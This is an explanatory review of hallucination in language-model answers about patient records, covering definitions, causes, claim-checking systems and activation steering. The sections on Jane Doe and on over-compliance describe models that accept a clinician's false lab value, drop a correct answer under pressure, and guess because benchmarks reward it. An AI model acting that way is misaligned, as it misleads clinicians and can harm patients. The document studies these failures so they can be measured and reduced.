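# Hallucination in clinical question answering by language models: causes, detection and mitigation through activation steering

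## The task, the error and the parts of a model involved

In clinical question answering, a clinician asks a large language model about a patient, and the model answers from the patient's notes. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its writing is usually fluent whether or not it is correct. A hallucination is a statement in the answer that the notes do not support. Hallucinations can harm patients. For example, a doctor may withhold the right drug because an answer mentions an allergy the patient never had. Activation steering is a proposed remedy that changes numbers inside the model as it writes, to push the text towards what the notes contain. Published results conflict on whether steering reduces hallucination without damaging answers that were already correct.

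### Questions about a patient's record

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of hospitals where clinicians can question a patient's chart through a chat window in the record system instead of searching the notes by hand. A typical use is at admission, when a doctor has to understand a patient's history quickly. Among the 68 Stanford patients in the paper's test set, the median patient had 400 notes, and one had 9,319. Clinicians also copy old notes into new ones, so a single note can mix today's findings with findings from an earlier stay.

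Much of the research uses a more manageable record, the discharge summary, which is a hospital's account of a patient's whole stay. It has sections such as Chief Complaint, Brief Hospital Course, Pertinent Results and Discharge Medications. A patient with three admissions has three summaries, often written by different doctors in different formats. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), the task is a conversation about one to five of these summaries. The clinician asks which symptoms led to the admission, then what the tests for those symptoms showed, then whether any of the symptoms brought the patient back to hospital. Each of these questions is followed by a request for the smallest set of note sections that fully supports the answer. This request is important in practice because a clinician who can find the right section can check the answer in seconds.

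Other versions of the task are narrower. EHRNoteQA, the dataset from which *Med-HEAL* (2026) collects its hallucinations, has 962 cases, each with a single question about discharge summaries. The ArchEHR-QA 2026 competition starts from questions that patients wrote. According to *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), answers can be at most 75 words long and can use only information from the notes. A model still needs general medical knowledge to interpret the notes, but Kim and colleagues ruled out any question that medical knowledge alone could answer.

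### Jane Doe

Jane Doe is a made-up patient adapted from the examples in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026). She came to hospital with abdominal pain. Her record lists her service (the department in charge of her care) as Medicine and her potassium level as 4.2 mmol/L, which is normal. The only allergy it lists is to Percocet, an opioid painkiller.

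A clinician asks which service is listed for Jane Doe, and the model answers "Medicine", which the record supports. This is a normal question, meaning that it contains no false claim and puts no pressure on the model, and steering should not change the answer.

Now the clinician asks what Jane is allergic to, and the model answers "Percocet and penicillin", although nobody had mentioned penicillin. This is a spontaneous fabrication, which means a hallucination in reply to a neutral question.

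In false-claim acceptance, the user makes a false claim and the model accepts it. Tripathi and colleagues open their paper with an example. A clinician writes that Jane's potassium is 6.2 and asks whether to give calcium gluconate, a drug that protects the heart when potassium is dangerously high. The model confirms the level and recommends the drug, even though the clinician may have misread a digit.

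Sycophancy is a related error, in which the model gives up a correct answer because the user presses for another. For example, the model first answers "Medicine", the clinician replies that the service is Endocrinology and tells it to change its answer, and it does. The new answer also contradicts the record, so the same answer can involve both errors, and studies do not always distinguish them in the same way. In Tripathi and colleagues' example of a "hallucination question", the user asserts that the service is Endocrinology and that the model's earlier answer was wrong. A good result on such prompts is evidence about how the model handles false claims and pressure, but it is very little evidence about whether the model would invent a penicillin allergy when asked a plain question.

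Finally, the clinician asks for anything that matters before prescribing pain relief. The model replies that Jane is under Medicine with abdominal pain and a potassium of 4.2. The record supports all of this, but the reply leaves out her Percocet allergy. This is an omission, which *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines as the absence of information that is in the source and required for safe care.

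Catching omissions requires a separate check, from the source to the model's text. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors review notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts. The doctors looked in the transcript for evidence supporting each sentence of the note, then checked each sentence of the transcript for information the note should have included but didn't. Either kind of error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Evaluating a remedy for hallucination requires both checks, because a model can hallucinate less by telling the clinician less. Cahoon and colleagues found that strong current models fail mainly through omission rather than hallucination.

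### True, false and faithful

In Jane Doe's case, a hallucination is a statement in the answer that the source record contradicts or does not support. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for distinguishing hallucination from factuality, which concerns whether a statement is true of the world. In their example, a document claims that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is still a hallucination because the user asked about the document.

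Suppose a clinician asks a model what Jane's record advises about painkillers, and the model replies that the record advises against naproxen because naproxen can irritate the stomach. Naproxen can do this, but the record contains no such advice. The clinician may now believe that a colleague examined Jane and decided she should avoid naproxen.

Conversely, an answer can be faithful to the record and still be wrong. If a nurse typed "Percocet" when Jane had named a different drug, a model that reports the recorded Percocet allergy will misinform the clinician. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same point about misleading sources in general. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that the average clinical note written by a human contains at least one error and four omissions. Steering, or any other method of keeping a model faithful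 to the record, does not prevent mistakes that come from the record itself.

Many studies define "hallucination" differently. The grading instructions in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) cover both claims that the input does not support and claims that are medically false. The thesis *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) covers only conflicts with world knowledge. A detector or remedy that does well under one definition may do badly under another, so comparing two results means first checking which definition each uses.

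Even when the patient's record is the only standard, some hallucinations are easier to catch than others. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking discharge summaries, separates claims that conflict with the record from claims that are simply not in it. If the record has aspirin at 81 mg and the summary has 325 mg, a checker can point to the line that proves the error. If the summary mentions an appendectomy that never happened, the checker has to search the whole record to confirm that it isn't there, which is hard when a patient has 400 notes.

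### Whether an inference counts

When one number in Jane's record is changed so that her potassium is 3.1 mmol/L, the model answers that she has hypokalaemia (low potassium). Laboratories usually put the lower limit of normal at about 3.5 mmol/L, but the word "hypokalaemia" appears nowhere in her notes, which raises the question of whether the model has made something up.

Published grading rules differ on whether calling a potassium of 3.1 "hypokalaemia" is a hallucination. The instructions in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* count diagnoses absent from the input as hallucinations but allow faithful paraphrase, so the verdict depends on whether the grader treats "hypokalaemia" as a diagnosis or a paraphrase of 3.1. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), one prompt tells the model to give the patient's value with its units and say whether it is normal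 or abnormal. Interpretation is therefore part of the task, and the hallucination check looks for values that are not in the data.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument against literal rules in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the clinical documentation software company Augnito. They observe that a doctor who writes a note interprets what the patient said. For example, a patient reports burning pain after meals and at night, and has taken ibuprofen every day for six months. The doctor writes "peptic ulcer disease", although nobody in the room used the term. A rule that accepts only explicit statements counts this as a hallucination. This inflates the measured hallucination rate, and developers who train a model to lower it may remove the reasoning that makes the note useful.

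To test this, they generated notes from 100 consultation transcripts and had a language model grade the notes twice. They first instructed the model to flag every claim that the transcript did not state directly, and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. They then instructed it to accept paraphrase, equivalent drug names and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and the rate fell to 9.1%, compared with 10.4% from human annotators.

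The gap is large and the basic point seems right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of inference, because the second judge also had access to medical reference databases and could look for evidence in every section of the note. A good part of the difference is vocabulary. In the one consultation that the paper breaks down, the two judges disagreed on ten claims. Five of those were translations such as "emesis" for vomiting or "lisinopril" for the brand name Zestril, which hardly anybody would call hallucinations. The match with the human annotators is only on average, so the judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims.

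The same consultation also shows how a looser rule can miss errors. The second judge accepted the phrase "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The generated note also gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year). In the transcript, he gives no age and says he smoked for about fifteen years, but not how much. These errors are small, but they are specific, plausible and unsupported, and a judge told to call something a hallucination only as a last resort could easily accept them.

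A middle option is to give inference its own grade. CuraView does this, as does the scale in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* by Abridge, another company whose software drafts clinical notes.

| Kind of claim | Vachhani and colleagues | Abridge | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the source | Supported | Directly supported | Strong support |
| Inferred from the source | Supported | Reasonable or questionable inference | Weak support |
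| No basis in the source | Hallucinated | Unmentioned | No support |
| In conflict with the source | Hallucinated | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Disagreement remains even with finer grades. Abridge, like Ye and colleagues, uses the example of a patient on metformin, a diabetes drug, whom the model describes as diabetic. Abridge calls this a reasonable inference when the conversation also covered HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels, while Ye and colleagues call it weak support. Neither grade is obviously wrong, since doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, and Abridge concedes that clinicians may disagree about where reasonable inference stops.

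"Hypokalaemia" is an easier case than diabetes because one recorded number and one agreed threshold are enough to establish it. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts a claim as hallucination only if the source neither contains nor entails it, which seems the better test for questions about a record. Under this test, "hypokalaemia" is not a hallucination because the record entails it, but "hypokalaemia caused by vomiting" is one if no note makes the connection. The test is stricter than the rule of Vachhani and colleagues, and probably should be, since a doctor who asks what is in the chart wants to know what colleagues found and can draw further conclusions herself. The model can also avoid the problem by writing "potassium 3.1 mmol/L, which is low".

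The choice of rule matters especially for steering. If steering makes a model more literal, the number of hallucinations counted under a strict rule will fall, even if the model has only stopped making useful inferences.

### Inside the model

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list a little. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the model's activations there. Activations change with the input text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

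Each layer has multiple attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. When the model has written "Jane Doe's service is", some heads may carry "Medicine" from the notes to that point, where it can influence the next word.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether an answer is hallucinated. Tripathi and colleagues train theirs on contrastive pairs. Both texts in a pair have the same record and question, such as whether Jane has a naproxen allergy, but one ends by rejecting the claim and the other by confirming it. A successful probe shows that the activations differ between the two cases, but the model may not use that difference when it generates an answer.

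The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. A hospital can't work out from the AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the alarm threshold and on how common hallucinations are.

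Steering changes a model's output by changing its activations. In a common version, researchers average the activations over the faithful endings and over the unfaithful ones, and the difference between the two averages is the steering direction. While the model writes, they add a multiple of this direction to its activations, and the multiplier is the steering strength. The model's weights don't change. Some systems steer all the time, while others add a gate, a detector that sets whether and how strongly to steer on each turn of the conversation, so that a question about Jane's service should be answered without steering. Any push of that size might change what a model writes, so a careful experiment also includes a random control, which applies the same size of push in a random direction or to randomly chosen parts of the model.

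## Why models state things the record does not contain

Language models invent facts about patients for several reasons, and activation steering can address only some of them. If the note listing a patient's allergies did not fit in the model's input, changing the model's activations will not recover the missing information. Steering might help if the note was in the input but the model relied on its training instead.

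Experiments on patient records show that models make more mistakes when they have to search and combine more notes. They also give some evidence that medical fine-tuning (further training on medical text) can make a model worse at this task. Researchers have proposed three other causes: the model lets learned knowledge override the text, answers when it should decline, or complies too readily with the user. The evidence for these three comes almost entirely from general question answering, such as trivia.

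### Combining evidence from several notes

To say how Jane's potassium changed between two hospital stays, a model has to find both values, match each to the right stay and compare them. Discharge summaries repeat the same headings and many of the same phrases, so the model can easily pick up the wrong line. If Jane had an earlier stay under Surgery, the model might answer "Surgery" when a clinician asks about her current service, which is a hallucination even though the word is in her record.

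*Med-HEAL* gives the most detailed breakdown of such errors. BioMistral-7B, a small model fine-tuned on medical research papers, answered the EHRNoteQA questions in its own words, and GPT-4o judged 348 answers (36.2%) to be wrong. The study counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including omissions. GPT-4o then labelled 98.0% of the wrong answers as factual errors, 82.2% as incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as fabricated sources; an answer could get more than one label. *Med-HEAL* concludes that the errors come mainly from a failure to integrate evidence and rarely from invention.

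The labels don't really support that conclusion. Almost any answer that disagrees with the reference answer counts as a "factual error", so the 98.0% figure is little help in identifying causes. A model can invent a fact without inventing a source for it, so the 5.2% figure may exclude most fabrication. "Incomplete reasoning" could describe a model that failed to connect two notes or one that left something out.

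*Med-HEAL* has a second, more useful list of six error types, without counts. The examples below are from the paper.

| Error type | Question | Model's answer | What the record has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Which drugs at discharge? | Metoprolol and lisinopril | Those two, warfarin and atorvastatin |
| Fabrication | How was the fracture managed? | A nail inside the bone | Total hip replacement |
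| Reasoning failure | What was the final diagnosis? | Pneumonia, an early working diagnosis | Congestive heart failure |
| Specificity | What was the potassium level? | "Low" | 3.1 mEq/L |
| Context confusion | Which procedure in the second admission? | Bypass surgery, from the first admission | Valve replacement |
| Temporal error | Antibiotics before or after culture results? | After | Two days before |

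The omission and the vague potassium answer contain no unsupported statement, so only the other four are hallucinations. Context confusion and temporal error are the clearest failures to combine evidence, and knowing how common they are would be very useful.

BioMistral's accuracy also fell as the number of notes rose, from 74.1% with one note to 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. This drop may reflect the model's small context window rather than just difficulty combining notes. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, is only about 4,000 tokens for BioMistral, and it has to hold the notes, the question, the instructions and the answer. *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides the records into a group of up to 3,000 tokens and a group of 3,000 to 7,000.

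| Notes per patient | Shorter records (average tokens) | Longer records (average tokens) | BioMistral's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 264 (1,812) | 145 (3,497) | 74.1% |
| 2 | 265 (2,085) | 144 (4,520) | 62.3% |
| 3 | None | 144 (5,102) | 38.9% |

Every patient with three notes is in the longer group, where the average record is too long for BioMistral's context window. The drop to 38.9% may therefore be largely due to text that did not fit. The drop from one note to two is harder to explain by length, because about 35% of the records are long in both cases. However, the long two-note records average about 1,000 tokens more than the long one-note records, which puts them over the limit on average. Separate accuracy figures for the records that fit would largely settle whether missing text explains these drops, but *Med-HEAL* does not report them.

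Other results suggest that the context window is not the whole explanation. Kweon and colleagues tested shorter records that fitted easily into every model. Llama2-13b-chat's score on these fell by 13.5% when the records contained two notes instead of one, while Camel-Platypus2-13b's fell by 5.21%. They ran the longer records only on models with a window of at least 8,000 tokens, but the accuracy of Mistral-7b-Instruct, a general model from the family that BioMistral is built on, still fell from 73.0% on the shorter records to 53.8% on the longer ones.

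Kim and colleagues found a smaller effect in newer models. Accuracy on questions about the content of the notes was on average 8.9 percentage points lower for patients with five notes than for patients with one, and 23 of the 24 models got worse as the number of notes grew. The models also chose the right supporting sections less often than the right answer, by an average of 22 points. The test is multiple choice, so a wrong answer is not quite the same as a hallucination in free text.

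Mistakes also carried over from one question to the next. The models were right 83.3% of the time after a correct answer and 74.9% of the time after a wrong one. Some of this gap is probably because some records are harder than others, and Kim and colleagues deliberately wrote wrong options that continue earlier mistakes. But a clinician's follow-up questions also build on earlier answers. If the model has placed Jane under Surgery, asking why she was there may lead it to describe an operation she never had.

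The best models made few of these errors. GPT-5.4 answered 98.3% of the content questions correctly, but it answered all of a patient's content questions correctly only 87.5% of the time. Failure to combine evidence is therefore a bigger concern for a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers than for one that uses a frontier model.

### Learned knowledge that overrides the text

When a model writes about a patient, both the patient's notes and the associations it learned in training affect the next word. These usually agree, but when they conflict, the model can follow the learned association and state something that isn't in the notes.

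*ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), a paper on steering models towards the supplied text, reports how often models answer general-knowledge questions from memory instead of from a passage. The passages contained false versions of well-known facts. For example, one credits John Williams with the score of *Titanic*, which James Horner wrote. On simple questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 35.3% of the time and the memorised answer 32.3% of the time. On questions that required several steps and involved several altered facts, it gave the memorised answer more often (17.2%) than the passage's answer (12.5%).

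These rates depend heavily on the instructions. With a prompt designed to make the model rely on the passage, Llama gave the passage's answer to 70.4% of the simple questions and the memorised answer to 15.4%. In the *Titanic* example, the unsteered model also pointed out that the passage was wrong, which many users would want. A similar warning could be useful in a hospital, as long as the model clearly separates what the record contains from what it is adding.

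The comparison with patient records is imperfect because a model has no memorised facts about Jane. It has learned what patients usually have. Penicillin is very common in allergy lists, so "penicillin" is a likely continuation after "allergic to", even when the notes mention only Percocet. The model can make the same kind of error when the notes simply leave the information out.

One case in *Med-HEAL* fits this explanation. A clinician asked what caused a stress fracture in a patient's upper thigh bone and how it was treated. According to the record, a drug caused the fracture and the patient had a total hip replacement, but BioMistral wrote that the patient had fallen and that surgeons had inserted a nail. Broken thigh bones are more typically caused by falls and treated with nails. GPT-4o correctly marked the answer as wrong, but its explanation also described how doctors typically manage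 such fractures, including with nails inside the bone, and did not mention the hip replacement in the reference answer.

A single case can't show that learned knowledge caused the error, since BioMistral may also have failed to find the right passage. Kim and colleagues' benchmark would allow a better test. Some of its wrong options are misreadings of the notes, while others are clinically plausible but absent from them. If learned knowledge is a major cause, models should choose the plausible but absent options more often than the misreadings, after allowing for how many of each there are.

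### Answering when the model should decline

Sometimes the correct answer is that the record does not contain the information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and grading discourage such answers. As Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument, early training rewards a model for predicting plausible text even when it is uncertain, and later training and evaluation reward it for doing well on tests, where guessing improves its score.

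A test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. If the test deducts *c* points for a wrong answer, the average score for guessing becomes *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a three-point penalty, guessing makes sense only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

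The clinical benchmarks create the same incentive to guess. Kim and colleagues require the model to choose one of five options, and EHRNoteQA has a complete reference answer for each question. Neither gives credit for declining to answer, so a hospital that chooses a model on these scores alone could get one that guesses. This doesn't prove that the incentive causes hallucinations about patients. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and then ask them questions that the record can't answer.

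Other researchers have studied whether a model's activations already differ between questions it can answer correctly and questions it can't. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia-style question, and classed the question as known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They computed a steering direction from the activations at the end of the known and unknown questions, before the model had written anything. They counted any attempt to answer an unknown question as a hallucination. When they trained one layer to move activations further along the direction, the model declined to answer more of the unknown questions, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 30–40%. Changing activations along this direction therefore affects whether the model answers, so the direction is useful for more than predicting errors.

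Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found related directions that indicate whether a model has information about a particular entity, such as a person. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mechanisms Ferrando's team identified in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, also affect how the chat versions behave. One interpretation of these "known entity" features is that a chat model declines to answer by default and that recognising the entity suppresses the refusal. If the model recognises the name but lacks the particular fact, the refusal may still be suppressed, and the model guesses.

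Jane's case shows why this may not fully carry over to patient records. Her notes list an allergy to Percocet but not the reaction it caused. If a clinician asks what the reaction was, the model should decline to answer. But Percocet is a very familiar name, so a familiarity signal might suppress the refusal, and the model might answer "hives". In the trivia experiments, "known" means that the model can recall the answer from training, whereas the answer to a question about Jane has to be in her record. A steering direction that separates known from unknown trivia may therefore not separate documented from undocumented facts, and a developer would have to test whether it does before relying on it.

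### Too much compliance with the user

In the earlier potassium example, the model accepts the clinician's false value of 6.2. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *H-Neurons* that hallucination in general is a form of this behaviour, which they call over-compliance. In their view, a model that makes up an answer to an unanswerable question is complying with the user's expectation of an answer.

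Their evidence comes from individual neurons in the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. They asked the model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then measured each neuron's share of its network's output while the model was writing the words of the answer. This share is the length of *hⱼ*, the part of the output that comes from neuron *j*, divided by the length of *h*, the total output.

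Researchers trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from measurements of a model's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are called "H-Neurons", and they make up less than 0.1% of the total in each of six models. In Gemma-3-27B, they identified wrong trivia answers with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the figures were 72.0% and 61.8%. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neurons did worse than random neurons on questions about things that don't exist.

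To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and higher factors amplify them. Amplification generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when a user objected and obey harmful instructions. The trend was not smooth in every model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control. They report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons for this experiment, so some of the effect could come from disturbing any similar set of neurons.

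The result on misleading passages is a problem for using H-Neurons on patient records. The test counts a model as over-compliant if it follows the supplied text and ignores what it learned in training, but a model answering a question about Jane should follow the supplied text. Suppressing these neurons might help the model reject a false potassium value from the clinician, but it might also make the model less faithful to her notes. Someone would have to measure both effects on the same model and records.

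Cavus and colleagues repeated part of the work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B. They could still predict wrong answers, with an AUROC for Gemma of 0.974 on biomedical questions but only 0.628 on questions from web searches. However, the neurons they selected were not uniquely informative. Of the 22 in Gemma, 19 were closely correlated in activity with neurons the classifier had left out, and the selection changed when they resampled the training data.

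Switching these neurons off slightly lowered accuracy, although it might be expected to raise it if they cause hallucinations. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. It fell to 48.2% when random neurons from the same layers were switched off instead, so more than half of the drop could come from the disturbance alone. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%, but rose to 50.4% with random neurons switched off. These results are hard to interpret because the grading counts refusals as wrong, so a model that hallucinated less and declined more could score lower. Cavus and colleagues did not test compliance, so the main causal claim of *H-Neurons* still needs an independent replication.

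Over-compliance is a natural explanation for false-claim acceptance and sycophancy, where the user pushes the model towards a wrong answer. It is a weaker explanation for the invented penicillin allergy, because the clinician only asked what Jane was allergic to, and "Percocet" would have fully answered the question.

Gao and colleagues also found that their classifiers still worked on the base models and that instruction training had changed the H-Neurons relatively little. This fits the argument that the tendency to guess begins in early training, but it doesn't show which feature of that training is responsible.

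### Medical fine-tuning and flawed notes

Medical fine-tuning changes the weights that earlier training set, including those that help a model follow instructions. A medical model may therefore not hallucinate less than a general one, though a hospital might expect it to. When *Med-HEAL* asked BioMistral to find errors in its own answers, it often produced unrelated biomedical text. If a clinician told such a model to answer only from Jane's notes, it might state general facts about opioids instead.

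BioMistral is an older model with a short context window, so its results don't isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning. Its accuracy is also uncertain, since *Med-HEAL* reports 63.8% in one experiment and 53.8% in another on the same questions. Kim and colleagues isolate the effect of fine-tuning better by comparing medical and general models that share a starting point.

| Medical model | Accuracy on content questions | General counterpart | Accuracy on content questions |
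|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 88.1% | Gemma 3 27B | 89.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 62.1% | Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% |
| MediPhi-Instruct | 64.9% | Phi-3.5-mini | 72.1% |
| MediPhi-Clinical | 70.7% | Phi-3.5-mini | 72.1% |
| MediPhi-PubMed | 72.1% | Phi-3.5-mini | 72.1% |

None of the medical models was clearly better and some were clearly worse, though MedGemma 4B was slightly better than Gemma 3 4B at identifying the supporting sections (49.5% against 47.7%). The comparison can't show whether weaker instruction-following caused the losses, because fine-tuning can change many abilities.

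The type of medical text a model is trained on seems to affect its accuracy. On Kweon and colleagues' shorter records, the general model Llama2-13b-chat answered 70.3% of questions correctly in free text. Asclepius-13b, which has the same base model but was trained on synthetic clinical notes, scored 75.2%, while qCammel-13, which was trained on synthetic conversations between patients and doctors, scored 66.2%. These models differ in more than their medical data, but the pattern makes sense. Training on notes should help a model answer questions about notes, while training on conversations might encourage it to answer from general knowledge.

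Finally, flawed notes can cause a model to make errors. If one of Jane's summaries lists the Percocet allergy and another lists no known allergies, the model might report only one of these statements, or explain the difference by claiming that she developed the allergy between stays. In a real example, the *Med-HEAL* fracture case, the record gives the cause as "phosphomax", which is probably a misspelling of the osteoporosis drug Fosamax. A model that corrects the spelling without saying so is probably right about the patient, but a strict grader could count the correction as a hallucination.

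The benchmarks are a poor measure of how often flawed notes cause hallucinations, partly because their creators remove some of the difficult cases. Kim and colleagues, for instance, deleted samples in which de-identification had damaged the section headings needed to answer a question. A direct test would take records with a clear answer, delete or contradict one line in each, and compare the model's answers before and after.

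## Checking an answer against the record

Researchers need a reliable way to count hallucinations before they can test whether steering reduces them. Most methods split the answer into single claims and retrieve the passages of the record that bear on each one. They then label each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed, and combine the labels into a score.

Suppose a clinician asks a model for a one-line summary of Jane Doe's admission, and it answers that she is under Medicine with a potassium of 6.2 mmol/L and a penicillin allergy.

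| Claim | Passage in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe is under Medicine | Service: Medicine | Supported |
| Her potassium is 6.2 mmol/L | Potassium 4.2 mmol/L | Contradicted |
| She has a penicillin allergy | Allergies: Percocet | Not addressed |

The record supports one of the three claims, so the hallucination rate is 67% by claim. The rate is 100% by sentence, because the answer is a single sentence that contains an error.

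### Splitting the answer into claims

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks text about a patient against the patient's own notes. The paper compares splitting the text into sentences with having a language model rewrite it as "atomic claims", which are short statements with one subject, one predicate and one object, like the three about Jane.

Sentences are a poor unit for checking text written by doctors. In human-written hospital notes, 19.8% of sentences were fragments, questions, instructions or statements too vague to be true or false, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims. Text written by a language model rarely had these problems, whether it was split into sentences or atomic claims.

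However, the rewriting step can introduce new errors. One summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, followed by three conditions that the tests had ruled out. The splitter produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which makes no medical sense. If a checker flags that claim, the splitter's mistake is counted against the model that wrote the summary.

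Answers to clinicians may be harder to split into claims than summaries are. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have typically tested existing fact-checking systems on formulaic texts about a single entity, which are a poor match for free-form medical answers. For example, a model might advise giving Jane calcium gluconate if her potassium rises above 6. A splitter that drops the condition turns sound advice into a false claim about her treatment.

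### Finding the relevant passages

VeriFact also splits the patient's notes into facts and stores each one as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each claim, it retrieves the facts with the closest embeddings. Stronger versions add a keyword search and a second model that reorders the results by relevance.

The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's agreement with clinicians more than any other setting. With the strongest search method, agreement on atomic claims was 70.9% with 5 retrieved facts, 85.3% with 25 and 88.8% with 50. Chung and colleagues stopped at 50 because of hardware limits, although agreement was still rising. When they restricted the search to the current admission, agreement at 50 facts fell to 83.6%.

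Retrieval is probably harder in a working hospital. The median patient in this test had 25 notes, compared with 400 for the Stanford patients described earlier, so 50 facts would cover a much smaller share of a Stanford patient's record. If the checker doesn't retrieve the line with Jane's service, it will mark a correct claim as unsupported. Copied notes make this more likely because the same fact can fill several of the 50 places. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but reworded copies remain.

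Retrieving a result from the wrong date can have the opposite effect. If Jane's potassium was 6.2 during an earlier stay, a search may return that result, and the checker may accept the claim about her current level. Chung and colleagues tried listing the facts in date order with timestamps instead of by relevance, and concluded that the format made little difference. This holds for sentences, but for atomic claims, agreement was 88.8% with dates and 86.0% without, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Dates may matter more for atomic claims because splitting a sentence into short claims usually removes the words that place them in time.

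Another option is to store the record as a graph, with links between diagnoses, drugs and test results. CuraView, by Ye and colleagues, does this so that it can follow links between items instead of relying on similar wording. Building the graph with prompts tailored to medical records cut the number of items per patient from 240 to 58 and joined seven disconnected pieces into one. It also raised the system's F1 score by 43.0%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong sentences that the system flags). But a smaller graph may leave out facts that the checker needs.

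To check a claim about a lab value, such as Jane's potassium, a database query may be better than a text search. *DOSSIER* turns the claim into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and looks for rows that prove it. It doesn't show the patient's records to a language model. But such a system can check only what the hospital stores in tables, and a query with the wrong test name or date may find nothing.

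### Labelling each claim

The simplest way to label a claim is to match medical concepts. MedCAT, an open-source tool, finds medical terms in a text and links them to entries in standard vocabularies. A checker can then flag any concept that is in the answer but not in the record. This would catch Jane's penicillin allergy but miss the false potassium level, because potassium is in both texts. Matching concepts alone also can't distinguish "history of diabetes" from "no history of diabetes".

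A trained entailment model instead judges whether a passage supports a claim. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one called *FaithLens*, which has 8 billion parameters and is small enough for a hospital to run itself. They first had a much larger model write explanations for claims whose correct labels were known. They discarded the examples that the larger model labelled wrongly and those whose explanations did not make the correct label more likely. They trained FaithLens on the remaining examples, then trained it further by rewarding correct labels and explanations that led an untrained small model to the correct label.

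The FaithLens paper reports that FaithLens outperforms GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 general tasks, but none of these involves patient records. FaithLens also has only two labels, faithful and hallucinated, so it would give the same label to the claims about Jane's potassium and her penicillin allergy. A clinician would have to read the explanations to learn that one claim conflicts with a recorded value and the other has no basis in the record.

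The third option is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade text. It can use as many labels as its designer wants and can interpret the notes, for example by accepting "hypokalaemia" for a potassium of 3.1. But its verdicts depend on its instructions, as the earlier comparison of strict and lenient grading showed.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) indirectly compares MedCAT with an LLM judge. Llama-3.1-8B wrote discharge instructions and revised them using a detector's feedback, and clinicians counted the hallucinations.

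| Feedback | All hallucinations | Unsupported conditions | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 29 | 8 | 8 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 10 | 2 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Revision with an LLM judge | 22 | 4 | 5 |

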